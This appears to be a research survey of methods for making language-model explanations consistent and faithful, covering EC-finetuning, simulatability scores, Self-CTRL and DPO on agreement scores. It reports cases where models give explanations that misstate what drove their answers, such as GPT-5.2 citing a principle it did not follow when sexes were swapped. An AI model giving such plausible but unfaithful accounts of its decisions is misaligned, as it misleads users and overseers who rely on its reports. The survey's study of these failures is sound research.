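# Training and decoding methods for making language-model explanations more consistent

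## What it means for an explanation to be consistent or faithful

People increasingly use language models to help with decisions in medicine, lending and law. When a user asks for the reasons behind an answer, the text the model writes in response is its explanation. The model may give different reasons if it is asked the same question again, and its answer to a related question may contradict the reasons it gave. Researchers have tried to reduce both problems by training models further, changing how the software picks each word, fixing the format of the output, and building systems in which a program computes the verdict from the stated reasons. Most of this work measures success by some form of agreement. Most users presumably want an explanation that reports what actually produced the answer, which is much harder to measure.

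### How a model writes an answer and a reason

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it takes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole output y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, given an input x, is therefore a product:

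P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The answer and the explanation both come out of this loop.

A language model usually picks each token by sampling, which means drawing it at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose a lending model has written "We refused this application because of", and the next token is "income" with probability 0.5, "debt" with 0.3 and "postcode" with 0.2. About half the runs will cite income. Each draw also affects what follows, since the likely continuations after "debt" concern debt, so one early draw can change the whole explanation. The temperature setting controls how much the draws vary, and values below 1 shift probability towards the most likely tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) samples explanations at a temperature of 0.7, which would change the probabilities in this example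 to roughly 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15, so the explanations would still vary considerably.

The position of the explanation also matters. A chain of thought is reasoning text that comes before the answer, and a post-hoc explanation comes after it, a distinction Zaman and Srivastava (2025) also draw in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. In the product above, text can influence only what comes later, so a post-hoc explanation cannot have caused the answer it explains. A chain of thought could have, because the model computes the probability of each answer token given both the question and the reasoning. However, the answer may still depend almost entirely on the question.

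### Four kinds of agreement

Papers in this field use "consistency" for at least four things.

*Repeat consistency* is how much a model's explanations agree when it runs several times on the same input. If ten runs on one loan application all cite debt, the explanations are fully consistent in this sense.

*Cross-input consistency* is agreement between an explanation for one input and the model's answers to related inputs. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, give the example of a model that explains its answer to "Can sparrows fly?" with "all birds can fly" and then answers "no" about penguins. (The "no" is correct, of course. The explanation is at fault, because it would lead a reader to expect "yes".)

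*Verdict support* is the degree to which an explanation favours the answer it accompanies over the opposite answer. In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé show that GPT-4 gives "use a lot of positive language" both as a reason why a hotel review is truthful and as a reason why it is deceptive.

*Attribution agreement* is the similarity between the input words that influenced the answer and those that influenced the explanation. Some papers confusingly call this self-consistency. In an example from Admoni and colleagues, a model picks the answer "windy" largely because of the words "sails" and "windy". One sampled explanation is influenced by the same words, and another by "calm seas" instead. Agreement can vary widely among samples. On one set of commonsense questions, the worst of five explanations for an answer averaged 0.05 on a rank-correlation scale with a maximum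 of 1, and the best averaged 0.32.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For verdict support, Admoni and colleagues point out that an explanation may strongly support its answer yet depend on different input words than the answer did.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is different from all four. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) supplied the definitions that most later papers adopt. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately represents the model's reasoning behind a prediction, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation next to it, and assumes the explanation describes how the model reached the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give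 that judge.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in its input when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users are drawn to the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

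Plausibility also varies with the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson where a doctor would spot the error. They add that a wrong prediction can come with a perfectly faithful explanation, one that accurately describes the bad reasoning behind it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. A few sentences can't capture all of a model's enormous computation, and for some inputs the missing part will matter. They therefore think it is better to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which task and over which inputs, than whether it is faithful.

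### Ten refusals and one reason

Suppose a model refuses ten loan applicants, five because of heavy debt and five because of their postcode. If it writes "insufficient income" in all ten cases and on every rerun, its explanations are consistent but unfaithful, because none of them gives the actual reason for the refusal.

Repeat consistency cannot catch this, and the other measures can miss it too. Verdict support is high because low income is a better reason for refusing a loan than for granting one. Cross-input consistency depends on which other applicants are tested. If one has a good salary and heavy debts, a reader who believed the explanation will expect an approval and see a refusal. But the model's answers will all match the explanation if the only applicants tested are badly paid and also have debts.

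Attribution agreement can be high even when an explanation is false, because it depends on which input words influenced the refusal and the explanation, not on what the explanation states. If the model writes the sentence about income whatever the application contains, hardly any input word influences that sentence, and the score should be low. But if the word "debt" triggers both the refusal and the sentence, agreement is high although the sentence is false.

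*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) relies on a more general version of this point, which goes back to Adebayo and colleagues (2018). If an explanation method gives the same output after someone randomises the model's weights, it explains nothing about the model. A sentence that a lender could paste under any refusal, from any model, likewise explains little or nothing about the model that made the decision.

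Supervised fine-tuning can easily produce a model whose explanations are consistent but not faithful. This method trains a model further on example outputs, adjusting its weights to raise the probability of each successive token in the examples. The training objective rewards matching the examples and has no term for what drives the model's decisions. If a lending model is trained on refusal letters that all cite income, it will write letters that cite income, regardless of what its refusals are based on.

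Explanations can also be inconsistent without being false. Suppose a model behaves as if every applicant starts with 100 points, loses 25 for heavy debt and 25 for living in a certain postcode, and needs 60 to get a loan. An applicant with both ends up with 50 points and is refused. With only one, she would have had 75 and been approved. If one run gives "heavy debt" as the reason and another gives "postcode", neither explanation is false, because the model would have approved her if the factor it names had been absent. But each is incomplete, and an explanation that named both factors would be better.

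When a model uses a chain of thought, its explanations may also differ between runs because its reasoning did. If the reasoning focused on debt in one run and on the postcode in the other, and the answer depended on the reasoning each time, then accurate explanations of the two runs would differ.

Some evaluation work conflicts with this. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume, usually without stating it, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under that assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs, so the debt-and-postcode model would fail. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption but leave its merits to later work. Herrewijnen and colleagues think it does not hold for language models, because removing a comma or rerunning the same input can change the output. They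 want evaluators to stop treating a single run as definitive evidence.

They seem to be right about sampled text, at least where the disagreement is small. Large disagreement is still a warning sign, because if a decision depended on two factors and ten runs each named a different one, at least eight of the explanations would be wrong.

### Why the tests are indirect

People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, there are no ground-truth labels to train or test against. Both *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) and *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) state that there is still no gold metric and treat current scores as proxies.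 Refuting an explanation is also much easier than confirming it. If the explanation for rejecting an applicant is "insufficient income", one other well-chosen applicant can refute it, but confirming it would require checking a very large number of applicants, perhaps every possible one.

Existing tests fall into four types. Some change the input, for instance by inserting a word, and if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions the change. Some measure simulatability, meaning how well an observer who has read a model's explanations can predict its answers to other inputs. Some compare the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. Others remove, shorten or corrupt the chain of thought, on the assumption that an unchanged answer did not depend on the reasoning.

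### The argument that these tests measure only agreement

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that such tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs agree with one another, rather than faithfulness. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and what goes on inside the model, but the tests mostly edit the model's inputs and compare its outputs. A model could therefore pass even if one set of parameters produced its answers and a separate set produced explanations to match. Passing is also provisional. Parcalabescu and Frank compare the tester to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours, since the suspect's story may have held up only because nobody has yet asked the question that breaks it.

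They treat self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The ten refusals make it hard to dispute that self-consistency is insufficient, but the claim that it is necessary seems weaker. They accept that a model might use shared parameters and still give contradictory answers, and the applicant with 50 points shows that two explanations can differ without either being false.

Parcalabescu and Frank support their argument with an experiment. Earlier papers had each tried their own test on their own models and data, so they ran the tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of Llama 2 7B's chains of thought that passed ranged from 1%, on a test that plants a misleading hint, to 58%, on a test that inserts a mistake into the reasoning.

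Such disagreement might only mean that each test catches a different failure. The results for GPT-2, a small and old model, are harder to explain this way. On the same task, it scored 100% on two of the chain-of-thought tests and 0% on the other three. GPT-2's answers barely change in response to edits of any kind. The hint test and the test that rewords the reasoning count an unchanged answer as a pass, while the other three count it as a failure, so the same insensitivity to edits produced both scores.

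Some of the spread is sampling noise. When they repeated the tests three times on one task for seven of the models, the results of the existing tests varied widely because each run generated new explanations. Their own measure, which compares influential input words, varied much less. They say it gets closer to the model's workings, but they still consider it a measure of self-consistency, like the others, rather than faithfulness.

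### Replies

A test of agreement can still show that an explanation is wrong, without looking inside the model. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) uses self-consistency checks to test faithfulness. If the model's explanation calls certain words important for a prediction, the model should not be able to make that prediction without them. If it can, the explanation is wrong. The paper finds that the results depend on the type of explanation, the model and the task, and advises against trusting such explanations in general.

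Zhao and Daumé reason similarly about verdict support, and treat an explanation that fails to favour its own answer as unfaithful. Their inference assumes that a faithful explanation must count against the opposite verdict, a premise they take from the philosophy and psychology of explanation. Someone who only wants an explanation to report accurately what drove the answer could reject that premise, since a bad decision may have rested on something that favours neither side.

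Deleting words from the input cannot always conclusively refute an explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been deleted, because it falls back on what it learned in training. They grant that this can count against an explanation that cited those words. But mangled text can also trigger refusals or other behaviour that the original input would not, in which case a changed answer is little evidence about the original decision.

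Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take a different line and put the definition itself in terms of behaviour: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In their set-up, other language models act as the observers. Each observer sees a question, the model's answer and a similar question, and predicts the model's second answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

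(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 0.3. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model's own explanations helped observers more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

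Mayne and colleagues interpret their result as a sign of some privileged self-knowledge, whereas Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that a model has no access to the process that generates its outputs. The result might also mean only that the same habits appear in a model's verdicts and its explanations.

Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 faced a driving dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the sexes were swapped.

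Parcalabescu and Frank would presumably object that this, too, measures agreement among outputs. Mayne and colleagues draw their related questions from real records that differ in at most two features. If low income and heavy debt usually go together in such records, the explanation "insufficient income" will help an observer predict the lending model's refusals even though income drove none of them. That might be enough for a bank that wants to forecast its own refusals, but it is less useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

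Zaman and Srivastava test faithfulness measures on cases where they know which explanation is faithful. To create these cases, they edit a model's knowledge in two ways that lead to the same answer for different reasons. One version contains the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, the other that she is a lawyer, and both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful to the first version but not to the second. A sound measure should rate the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one, and random guessing would get half the pairs right.

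None of the seven tests beat chance in all eight settings, which paired four tasks with two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. The most reliable test, which rewords the chain of thought, did significantly better than chance in five settings. The test that replaces the reasoning with dots picked the right explanation in 82% of fact-checking pairs with one model and 28% with the other. Tests that return only pass or fail scored near zero. These scores probably exaggerate the tests' weakness, because such tests often give both explanations the same result, and a tie counts as a miss.

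These numbers warrant caution because the main experiments planted the false facts through the prompt without changing the model's weights, the explanations were synthetic, and on one of the four tasks a check suggested that the edits had not taken effect. Four of the tests were also run on models of up to 72 billion parameters, with no clear trend. Still, if a test cannot detect a reason that the experimenters planted, it is hard to see why anyone should rely on it where the reason is unknown.

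Relying on one proxy is riskier in training, because the model may learn to improve on that proxy and nothing else. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* examines where gains on one proxy carry over to another, without claiming that any of them is valid, and argues for evaluating with several at once.

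## Fine-tuning on explanations that agree across related questions

If a model's explanations contradict its answers to related questions, one obvious remedy is to train it on examples that don't contradict one another. Chen and colleagues do this with explanation-consistency fine-tuning (EC-finetuning), which aims for cross-input consistency. They released the method in January 2024 and published it at the computational linguistics conference COLING in 2025.

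### Building the training data

The method starts with a question and an explanation, for example "Can sparrows fly?" and "all birds can fly". From this pair, GPT-4 writes follow-up questions that someone could answer using the explanation, such as "Can penguins fly?" Claude 2 then answers each follow-up in line with the explanation, such as "all birds can fly so penguins can fly". The researchers fine-tune the target model, LLaMA-2 13B, on the new questions, answers and explanations. They used two models to write the data because language models tend to favour their own outputs.

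The method deliberately allows false answers like this one. Claude 2 is prompted to stick to the original explanation "even if the reasoning or claims in the starter QA are wrong". In one of the prompt's worked examples, the claim that omnivores can use chopsticks leads to the conclusion that pigs can use them too. The fine-tuned model therefore learns to apply a premise to new cases whether or not it is true. The explanation in the sparrow example needed fixing, but training on data made this way can only change the answer.

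The initial examples come from question-answering datasets, and the follow-up answers come from Claude 2. No step tests why LLaMA-2 gave a particular answer, so any improvement in the faithfulness of its explanations would be a side effect.

### Scoring explanations with follow-up questions

The score comes from an earlier paper by an overlapping team. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call it simulation precision. A reader sees a question with the model's answer and explanation, then infers what the model will answer to several follow-up questions. Some follow-ups have to be left out because the explanation does not settle them. "Omnivores can eat meat", for instance, gives the reader no idea whether the model thinks pigs can use chopsticks. For the rest,

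precision = (follow-up answers that match the reader's inference) ÷ (follow-up questions that the explanation settles)

For example, GPT-4 might write ten follow-up questions, and the explanation might let a reader predict the model's answers to eight of them. If six of those eight predictions are correct, the score is 0.75.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's post-hoc explanations scored 84% for precision and its chains of thought 81%, compared with about 50% for guessing. As a check, Chen, Zhong and colleagues forced a model to explain the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people like would probably not raise precision.

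The score suits questions with short answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends it to tasks such as news summarisation. There, a reader may be able to infer from an explanation that a summary will mention an opening ceremony, but cannot infer the summary's exact wording.

EC-finetuning uses Claude 2 in place of a human reader. On a sample of 100 follow-up questions, Claude 2 agreed with human annotators 73.5% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (73.8%). This makes it a reasonable substitute, though readers evidently often disagree about what an explanation implies.

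A bigger concern is that Claude 2 wrote both the follow-up answers used to train LLaMA-2 and the expected answers for the test, apparently with the same prompt. Some of the improvement may therefore come from LLaMA-2 learning to interpret explanations as Claude 2 does. Having human readers score the final models would have helped to settle this.

### Results on LLaMA-2 13B

Chen and colleagues trained the model on four datasets, one of general knowledge and three of medical questions, and also tested it on seven datasets not used in training. All figures in the table are percentages.

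| Measure | Baseline | EC-finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency on related questions, four training datasets | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Consistency on related questions, seven unseen datasets | 76.1 | 79.4 |
| Consistency on rephrased questions, seven unseen datasets | 73.7 | 77.1 |
| Accuracy, four training datasets | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Accuracy, seven unseen datasets | 66.5 | 68.8 |

The baseline is a copy of LLaMA-2 fine-tuned on a mixture of the same datasets without the added follow-up questions. This is a fairer comparison than the original LLaMA-2 would have been, but the EC-finetuned model was still trained on extra examples written by two stronger models. A second baseline, trained on as many extra examples written without the instruction to agree, would have shown how much of the gain came from the agreement.

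Chen and colleagues argue that EC-finetuning differs from ordinary fine-tuning, since the gain in consistency did not correlate with the gain in accuracy across datasets. Eleven datasets are too few for that to prove much, but on three of the unseen ones, accuracy fell by 3 or 4 points while consistency on related questions rose by a similar amount, so better answers can't explain the gain in consistency there.

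The gains are also uneven. One medical dataset, whose score rose from 60.8 to 73.1, accounts for almost half of the average gain on the training datasets. On rephrased questions, about half of the average gain comes from PubMedQA, a biomedical research dataset whose score rose from 70.2 to 81.9. Scores on two other datasets barely changed, and the score on BoolQ, which contains general yes/no questions, fell from 73.9 to 72.3, although Chen and colleagues write that every dataset improved on both types of question. Each BoolQ figure has a standard error of just over one point, so the fall may be noise, and so may the smallest gains.

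The follow-up questions in the training data are related questions, not rewordings, so any gain on rephrased questions is a by-product. A method aimed at agreement across paraphrases would train the model to give the same answer and explanation to several wordings of one question. That might well make the model more stable, but the stability would be weak evidence of better explanations, because a reader who knows the answer to "Can sparrows fly?" will expect the same answer to "Are sparrows able to fly?" whatever the explanation was.

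Chen and colleagues also tried having LLaMA-2 13B write its own training data. On StrategyQA, consistency rose by 4.4% relative to the baseline, compared with about 10% when GPT-4 and Claude 2 wrote the data. Accuracy fell by 5.4% with the LLaMA-written data, which they present as a trade-off for small models. One possible cause is that a weaker model makes more false statements, which the method then spreads to new questions.

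EC-finetuning raised consistency by 5.7% in relative terms when the model's answer was correct, but by only 1.2% when it was incorrect. (The paper's table gives averages of 5.8% and 0.8%, but the seven figures it lists for incorrect answers average 1.2%.) Chen and colleagues suggest that the model gets a question wrong when the question is beyond its ability, and then makes up inconsistent explanations. Inconsistency also became a slightly better warning of a wrong answer. The correlation between an explanation's consistency and the answer's correctness rose from 0.10 to 0.19, which is still weak.

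### Changing the explanation or changing the answers

Precision compares an explanation with later answers, so it can rise because either of them changed. Chen and colleagues give an example of each.

When asked whether the television series *The Flash* would have a fourth season, the baseline wrote that the show had been on for three seasons and that shows are typically cancelled after three. This explanation scored 0. After EC-finetuning, the model wrote that the network had renewed the show for a seventh season, which scored 0.74. Chen and colleagues describe the new explanation as more precise and less overgeneralised. It also seems to support the opposite answer, so the model may simply have corrected a factual error.

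The other question was whether the film *Age of Ultron* came out after *Winter Soldier*. Both models explained that *Age of Ultron* was released in 2015 and *Winter Soldier* in 2014, and their explanations differed only in that the EC-finetuned model gave the full titles. Yet the score rose from 0.06 to 0.95, because the baseline had contradicted its own dates on nearly every follow-up question, while the fine-tuned model gave answers consistent with them.

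These changes affect faithfulness differently. If only the explanation changes, the model decides as before and may now describe its decisions better. If the later answers change, the explanation may become true because the model has started to behave as it described. For example, EC-finetuning might train the lending model that cites "insufficient income" to refuse other applicants with low incomes. The model might then start to base its refusals on income, which would make its later explanations more faithful but also change its lending policy. It might instead keep refusing people because of debt, and precision could rise in either case.

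Chen and colleagues don't report how often each kind of change happened. That is probably the most important missing number for anyone who wants to explain an existing model without altering its decisions.

### Whether narrow explanations have an advantage

The score leaves out any question that the explanation does not settle, so a model can score higher by giving narrower explanations. GPT-4 also writes the follow-up questions to fit each explanation, so narrower explanations get easier questions. "All birds can fly" leads to questions about penguins, ostriches and kiwis, and a model that answers them correctly will contradict the explanation. "Sparrows can fly" leads to questions about different sparrows, which the model will probably answer consistently with the explanation.

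Chen, Zhong and colleagues anticipated this and paired precision with a second measure:

generality = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of follow-up questions that the explanation settles)

If all the follow-ups are near-copies of one another, their similarity is close to 1 and generality is close to 0. The evaluation of EC-finetuning reports precision but not generality. Chen and colleagues checked whether a model could raise its score by writing longer or shorter explanations, and found no significant correlation between score and length. But length is a poor proxy for breadth, because a short explanation like "All birds can fly" can cover roughly ten thousand species.

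There is some evidence against this worry. In the 2023 experiments, the correlation between precision and generality was between −0.01 and 0.05, so narrow explanations had no visible advantage. However, those models had not been trained to score well on precision. EC-finetuning encourages high scores only indirectly, because the model imitates examples and never receives the score as a reward. Many of those examples also apply a general premise to a new case. Narrow explanations have an advantage in principle, but it is unclear whether EC-finetuned models make use of it.

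A narrow explanation is sometimes better than a general one. If a model has learned that sparrows fly as an isolated fact, "sparrows can fly" is a more faithful explanation than a rule about all birds. But narrow explanations are a problem when the model follows a general rule. If a lending model refuses everyone with heavy debt, "this applicant owes £41,300 on two credit cards" could score very well without helping the next applicant predict the model's decision.

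### What the score can say about faithfulness

Chen and colleagues list consistency, plausibility and faithfulness as three "orthogonal" metrics, and do not present their score as a measure of faithfulness. Chen, Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, call simulatability a special case of faithfulness in which a human has to predict the outputs. On their account, a model's raw weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation that no human could use. This holds if faithfulness means only that the explanation allows someone to predict the outputs, but not if it concerns what drove the answer, because a prediction can be right for the wrong reason.

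A low score is more informative than a high one, but neither is conclusive. Suppose a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, then answers "no" when asked whether pigs can. Chen, Zhong and colleagues point out that the answer might still be consistent with the explanation, if the model wrongly treats pigs as non-omnivores. They still have readers rely on human knowledge, because checking the model's factual assumptions for every follow-up question would take too long.

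Even when the score is high, the reader might have predicted the answers without the explanation. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model explains that very low blood pressure can starve the heart of oxygen, and the follow-up asks whether this could happen to a patient with a systolic pressure of 50. A doctor would expect "yes" without reading the explanation. Claude 2 is prompted to answer "unknown" if the explanation does not directly help, which gives some protection, but an explanation can be relevant even when the reader doesn't need it to predict the answer.

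The published results can't rule out that EC-finetuning merely made LLaMA-2's answers more predictable. Mayne and colleagues compare predictions made with and without the explanation, as do *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). In such a comparison, more predictable answers alone would improve both predictions without increasing the difference between them.

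### A forerunner that measured the two separately

An older paper, *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022), used separate training objectives for consistency and faithfulness. It trained BERT, a small language model, to answer questions about a document and select the sentences that justified its answers. The consistency objective, called data consistency, masked random words in the input and penalised the model if its scores for the sentences changed. The faithfulness objective rewarded the model when its answer stayed the same given only the selected sentences and changed given only the others.

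Each objective improved the property it targeted. On reading-comprehension questions, the average change in sentence scores after masking fell from 7.83 to 3.01. On a fact-checking task, the model gave the same answer 97% of the time when it saw only the sentences it had selected, up from 85%. But it also gave the same answer 84% of the time when it saw only the sentences it had not selected, so the selected sentences were usually sufficient but seldom necessary.

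Atanasova and colleagues report these faithfulness figures only for the model trained on the faithfulness objective, so their results don't show whether training for consistency alone would have made the explanations more faithful.

### Successors from 2026

Chen and colleagues tested no models larger than 13 billion parameters and left larger ones for future work. Two later projects improve on EC-finetuning in different ways, and both train on the model's own behaviour.

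*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Its main model, Llama-3.1-8B, is smaller than the one Chen and colleagues used. The method can train the explanations and the behaviour separately. The explanations are also more general, because the model describes how it handles a class of inputs rather than why it gave one answer.

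In one experiment, the researchers taught the model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias. For half of the coins, they trained the model only on the flips, and it could not reliably state the biases. They then rewarded it for stating biases that predicted its own flips. On coins left out of this stage, the fit between the stated biases and the model's flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. The stated biases fit the true ones about as well, with an R² of 0.63. This fit with the true biases is better evidence than a gain in precision, because the researchers had set the biases and knew the correct answers.

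In another experiment the model described when it would refuse requests of a certain kind, such as those that invite hate speech, and a panel of language-model judges scored whether its responses complied with the description. Pres and colleagues then measured how much the descriptions helped Gemini 2.5 Flash predict refusals, using the same formula as Mayne and colleagues. Training only the explanations raised this score from −0.09 to 0.81. (A negative score means that the predictions were worse with the explanation than without it.)

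Training only the behaviour cut the success rate of attacks on a benchmark of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but left the prediction score at −0.29. The judges rated the responses as more consistent with the descriptions, yet the descriptions did not help Gemini predict the responses. Pres and colleagues suggest that the descriptions were still vague, so different models interpreted them differently. A similar problem could have arisen in EC-finetuning wherever the answers changed to fit the explanation, because Claude 2 both wrote the training answers and acted as the reader.

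Optimising directly for consistency also led to empty explanations. In early attempts, the model often reported that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which may have been accurate but was useless for predicting when it would refuse. To prevent this, the researchers had to add structured prompts, extra rewards and judges with conflicting ethical views. They also had to include training requests that the model would refuse, since a vague rule and a specific one can score equally well if the model complies with everything. Qwen3-8B, a more permissive model, had this problem.

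In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, alongside Qwen3-8B. They edited prompts and measured how the responses changed, rather than having another model decide what would be consistent. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An explanation that attributes the mistake to the parameter names therefore has experimental support, which no explanation in the EC-finetuning data has.

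Even with this better data, training models to write such explanations had mixed results. In a test with cues planted in the prompt, the 397B model's accuracy at attributing its answer to the cue rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but the 8B model did not improve. On new cases of naturally occurring behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The explanation about *The Flash* is specific, but that alone does not make it accurate.

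Karvonen and colleagues had more success with a simpler task, in which the model answers yes or no when asked if a given edit would change its behaviour. Both models improved substantially on new cases, including prompts from a different source, and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript. Peter Hase and Christopher Potts trained models on simulated predictions in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) and saw much less transfer. Karvonen and colleagues report that Hase and Potts's method gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on general benchmark questions.

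Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the trained models used knowledge of their own workings. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. With the same training data, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Mayne and colleagues had interpreted their own results as a sign of privileged self-knowledge, but the models in this test had no advantage in predicting themselves. They seem to have learned how a particular model behaves, which can make an explanation more accurate without any access to what produced the answer.

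## Preference training on scores of agreement

In explanation-consistency fine-tuning, the same model answers the questions and explains the answers, so its score can rise because either the answers or the explanations changed. Two other projects avoid this problem by training a copy of the model to explain the decisions, while the original model keeps making them. A program scores the explanations without human judgement. Zhao and Daumé (EMNLP, November 2025) score verdict support. Admoni and colleagues score attribution agreement in a paper first released in 2025 as *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations*, with the final version published in the Findings of ACL in July 2026.

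### Turning scores into training pairs

In both projects, the model answers a question, and the researchers sample several post-hoc explanations of that answer and score each one. They pair a high-scoring explanation with a low-scoring one, then train a copy of the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the high-scoring explanation more likely relative to the low-scoring one.

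Admoni and colleagues sample five explanations per answer and pair the best with the worst. Zhao and Daumé sample 80, half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 1.2 for more variety. For hotel reviews, they draw eight pairs per review from the top and bottom tenths and discard any pair whose scores are both above or both below zero. For product reviews, they use the top and bottom twentieths and keep such pairs, because many explanations scored low. A preferred explanation could therefore count against the verdict, as long as the rejected one counted against it more.

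A preference pair records which of two texts scored higher, but not by how much or whether the cause was better evidence, a different tone or a handy phrase. The copy trained on these pairs learns whatever distinguishes the higher-scoring texts from the lower-scoring ones.

### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to train language models on human preferences, without reinforcement learning. For one pair of explanations, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

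loss = −log σ( β × [ log( P(w) / P₀(w) ) − log( P(l) / P₀(l) ) ] )

Here w is the preferred explanation and l is the rejected one. P(w) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to w, given the question and the answer. P₀(w) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The term log(P(w) / P₀(w)) measures how much more likely the preferred explanation has become, and log(P(l) / P₀(l)) measures the same for the rejected one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The loss is small when training has made the preferred explanation much more likely relative to the rejected one.

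The factor β controls how far the model can move from the reference model before the loss has little left to fall. At the start of training, P equals P₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred explanation and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the value Zhao and Daumé use, the loss falls only to 0.63, so moving further can still reduce it substantially. With β = 5, it falls to 0.001, and moving further can reduce it very little. Admoni and colleagues use values between 5.1 and 8.8, which may partly explain why their models changed so little.

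*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out where the formula comes from. Suppose each output y has a score r(y), and the aim is to get high scores while staying close to the reference model. The best possible model is then

P(y) = P₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives r(y) = β log(P(y) / P₀(y)) + β log Z. Z is the same for every explanation of one answer, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another. What remains is the expression inside σ, and σ turns this difference in scores into the probability that someone would prefer w to l. DPO trains the model to make the recorded preferences probable.

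The loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two explanations. Training can widen that gap by making the preferred explanation more likely or the rejected one less likely. It can also make both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. As with supervised fine-tuning, the loss has no term for what drove the answer, so whether training favors explanations that reflect it depends on the score used to rank them.

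### Verdict support as a change in log-odds

Zhao and Daumé call their score prediction-explanation consistency, or PEX. It measures how much an explanation changes the model's confidence in its own verdict. They express confidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the verdict's probability divided by the probability of the opposite verdict:

score = log( P(verdict | input, explanation) / P(opposite | input, explanation) ) − log( P(verdict | input) / P(opposite | input) )

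Suppose a model gives "truthful" a probability of 0.9 from a review alone, and 0.6 from the review followed by the model's own explanation. The log-odds fall from log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2, to log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.4, so the score is about −1.8. "Truthful" is still the more likely answer, but the explanation has made it less likely. If the probability had risen from 0.9 to 0.95, the score would have been about +0.7. Zhao and Daumé count scores below 0 as inconsistent and, following a convention in statistics, scores above 2 as consistent. To reach 2, an explanation would have to raise the probability from 0.9 to about 0.985.

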